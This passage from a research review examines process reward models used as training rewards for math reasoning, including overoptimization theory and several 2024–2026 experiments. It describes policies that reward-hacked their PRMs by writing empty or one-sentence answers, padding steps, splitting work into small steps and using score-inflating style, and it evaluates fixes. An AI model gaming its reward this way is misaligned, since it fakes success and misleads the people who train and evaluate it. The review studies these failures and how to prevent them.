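accuracy gain / sd(Y) ≥ (1 / r) × [score gain / sd(S) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's chains, of each chain's new probability divided by its old one, minus 1. If the new policy writes only chains from a set that used to make up one in 1,000, and keeps their relative frequencies, χ² is 999. For that policy, with the correlation of r = 0.381 that Shihab and colleagues measured for Math-Shepherd, the average score would have to rise by more than 29 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any gain in accuracy. Scores between 0 and 1 with an ordinary spread cannot rise that far. The old correlation therefore no longer guarantees a gain, though the theorem does not show that accuracy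 would fall.

The bound suggests penalizing the policy for moving too far. Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in a chatbot experiment, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with a penalty based on χ² instead raised it to 16.94. The usual penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved, raised it to 16.81. Both results use the best penalty strength, which a developer would have found harder to identify without access to the true reward.

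Earlier work had described how performance changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fitted this curve to reinforcement learning:

true reward gained = d × (α − β × log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on factors such as the reward model's size. The gain peaks and then declines, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the true reward at any given distance, so its use in that setting was to keep the policy from going too far. This is compatible with the benefit Laidlaw and colleagues found.

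*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. Performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes the level set by log M, further optimization doesn't improve performance. Doubling that level requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Both studies used general reward models trained on comparisons between answers, so the details of their curves may not apply to PRMs.

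### Training on PRM scores alone

Most of the training runs below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of chains for each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each chain's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes chains with above-average rewards more likely. If a PRM inflates every chain score in the group by the same amount, the subtraction removes the inflation and training is unaffected. Unequal inflation harms training because it makes some wrong chains score higher than the rest.

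Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in this way on the 2024 AIME problems, with PRM scores as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had begun to answer every problem with only one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

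That sentence contains no mathematics, and so no mathematical error, so a PRM that judges steps can reasonably give it a high score. The chain's score was its lowest step score, which for a one-step chain is the score of that step. Using this score as the whole reward was a mistake because the policy could get a high reward without giving an answer.

The Skywork run failed differently, with the policy writing elaborate but faulty solutions. Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the higher reward was due to the solutions' style. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, without changing the mathematics.

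| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style, because rewording left the reasoning unchanged. When they reworded ordinary chains, the scores from a larger Skywork PRM fell by only 0.02 on average, so the trained policy had probably found wording that this PRM scores highly. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions as well would have been a better control, because training could not have caused any drop in their scores.

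The other 57% could come from better reasoning, from stylistic features that survived the rewording, or from mathematical content that raises the score without being correct.

Accuracy could reveal little of any benefit because a policy this small solves so few of the problems. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so a peak of 3–4% is about one problem. A reward based on the answer key would also rarely have had a right answer to reinforce. The inflation is still clear, because the Skywork PRM, which is meant to estimate the chance of success, gave an average score of more than 0.8 to chains that failed at least 96% of the time. Tiwari and colleagues also found that text optimized to raise the score could inflate it on flawed solutions, strongly for the smallest of three PRMs and little or not at all for the other two.

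Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy of the same size and tested it on six benchmarks, most of them easier. They compared rewards from Qwen's PRM before and after PRISM training. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives results for a policy rewarded by an answer checker instead. Its PRM-only figures are identical to PRISM's baseline, so the two papers evidently share that run.

| Benchmark | Qwen's PRM | PRISM | Answer checker |
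|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% | 71.1% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% | 39.8% |
| Minerva Math | 6.3% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% | 15.3% |

PRISM did better on three benchmarks, worse on two and the same on AIME. Only the GSM8K gain is large in number of problems solved, at about 150 out of 1,319. The AMC gain is five problems out of 83, and the Minerva loss is one problem. Reducing false positives seems to have made the PRM a better source of rewards, but on GSM8K the resulting policy still scored 29 points lower than the policy trained by checking answers.

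PRM-only training harmed a larger policy far less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 40.9% accuracy on the same six benchmarks when trained with the PRM alone, and 42.0% when trained with the answer checker. A stronger policy may write chains more like those the PRM judges accurately, or training may have changed this policy less.

A PRM also has to give the policy's chains sufficiently different scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the rewards for the starting policy's outputs vary little, the true reward rises slowly in training, even when the reward model ranks outputs accurately. For example, two PRMs could rank a policy's chains identically, but one might score them from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other from 0.50 to 0.52. Under the conditions of the proof, the true reward would rise faster with the first. The same PRM may also spread out one policy's scores and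 place another's close together, so no accuracy benchmark can identify the best PRM for every policy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which should offset part of this effect but also magnifies any noise in closely spaced scores.

### Giving credit by the worst step

Cheng and colleagues argue that much of the trouble comes from how standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, sometimes with a discount for later ones. They replace the sum with the minimum, so every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. The table shows both methods for the pens chain.

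| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the sum, the wrong step gets more credit than the step after it. Padding at the end would raise the credit of all four steps under the sum but not under the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models. When they assigned credit by summing step scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. The policy learned to write high-scoring steps that planned a solution without carrying it out, and by step 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Assigning credit by the minimum step score gave much better results.

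| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Answer checker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

In the "both" runs, only about 800 of 8,000 problems had answers to check, and the PRM supplied the rest of the reward. The runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to match the runs with only the answer checker on MATH-500.

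Cheng and colleagues report the best version of each policy saved during training, which makes PRM-only training look better. In the PRM-only run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy began to exploit the PRM at around step 270, when the PRM's reward rose and accuracy dropped sharply. Choosing a version from before the drop requires someone to check answers. The combined run's 53.3% also depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which its policy solved nine more than either of the others. On the other four benchmarks, the three kinds of training differ by less than one point for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With Qwen2.5-7B, the combination did better more consistently.

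The late failure resembles the one Tiwari and colleagues saw with Qwen's PRM. The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and still got high rewards. Cheng and colleagues explain that a PRM processing text from left to right scores such a line before the lack of a solution can affect the score. Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest step score as the reward, so taking the minimum discourages padding but does not prevent empty answers.

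Checking some answers helped with this problem but did not fully prevent it. In a run with the PRM's rewards doubled, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker still accepted as correct, and the PRM did not score them lower. Training collapsed within five steps after these solutions first appeared.

### Runs in which a PRM helped

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that rewarded a single empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, improved training in two 2026 studies. Both studies gave it a narrower role and relied primarily on the answer checker.

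Agrawal, Liu and Huang's method, VeriGate, uses the PRM when every chain in a GRPO group is wrong and ignores it when the group contains both right and wrong answers. When every chain is wrong, the answer checker gives them all the same reward, so the policy can't learn which were better. This happened on 45.6% of MATH training problems for their 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and still on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

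| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| PRM only, using the product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Answer checker only | 24.8% |
| Answer checker, with the product used in all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |
| VeriGate's step credit without the answer checker | 21.7% |

Most of the difference between a harmful PRM and a helpful one comes from using the PRM only on groups whose answers are all wrong. The gain over the answer checker alone is 3.0 points for the smaller policy and 1.6 points for the larger one. Agrawal, Liu and Huang describe these gains as about 20% and 12%, but those figures are averages of relative changes, so the larger policy's rise from two to three AIME problems out of 30 counts as a 50% gain. Dr. GRPO, an improved version of GRPO that uses no PRM, averaged 26.6% with the smaller policy, so some of the benefit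 was available without a PRM.

They also scored the trained policies' chains with Math-Shepherd, a PRM not used in training. Both policies in this comparison gave right answers less than 2% of the time. Chains from the PRM-only policy averaged 0.51 on Qwen's PRM but 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, while chains from VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The PRM-only policy's large gap is good evidence that it had learned to exploit Qwen's PRM in particular. VeriGate's higher score on Math-Shepherd is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because its answers were no more accurate.

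VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its score and all later scores, then compares these sums across the group. Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that adding the same constant to every sum makes no difference, but their proof does not cover a PRM that adds a constant to every step score. An extra 0.1 per step would raise the sums for the pens chain by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which favours early steps and longer chains. In the groups where VeriGate uses the PRM, the model could therefore still have an incentive to add steps, as Cheng and colleagues warn.

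*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the PRM only to find the first error in chains with wrong answers. It treated the first step scoring below 0.8 as the error, a cut-off chosen on ProcessBench. In the pens chain, that is step 3, so steps 1 and 2 would get half the credit of a correct chain, and steps 3 and 4 would get none. Raising a step's score from 0.9 to 0.99 doesn't change the reward, because only crossing the cut-off can. A chain with the right answer gets full credit whatever its PRM scores, so padding it doesn't increase the reward.

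The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. The middle method adds the chain's mean step score to the reward for a right answer.

| Policy | Answer checker only | Mean step score added | PRM finds the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Adding the mean step score made all three policies worse than training with the answer checker alone, while using the PRM to locate errors made all three better. The gains are modest, and about two-thirds of Qwen3-8B-Base's gain comes from one competition, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

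Liu and colleagues chose this method because failed chains often begin well. Of 3,000 wrong chains, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, as judged by the PRM. They also took 2025 AIME problems that a policy had failed in all 32 attempts and had the policy continue from the correct openings of those attempts. This produced at least one right answer on 8 of the 30 problems in the set. But each opening got 32 continuations, so a problem could get up to 1,024 further attempts. That many attempts from scratch might also have solved some of these problems.

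The policy could exploit even this limited role. It could increase its reward by splitting its work before the error into many small steps, because text that would have been part of a large faulty step then received credit as part of small correct ones. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding credit from a question-length stretch of text just before the error. The policy then wrote far fewer steps, and accuracy improved.
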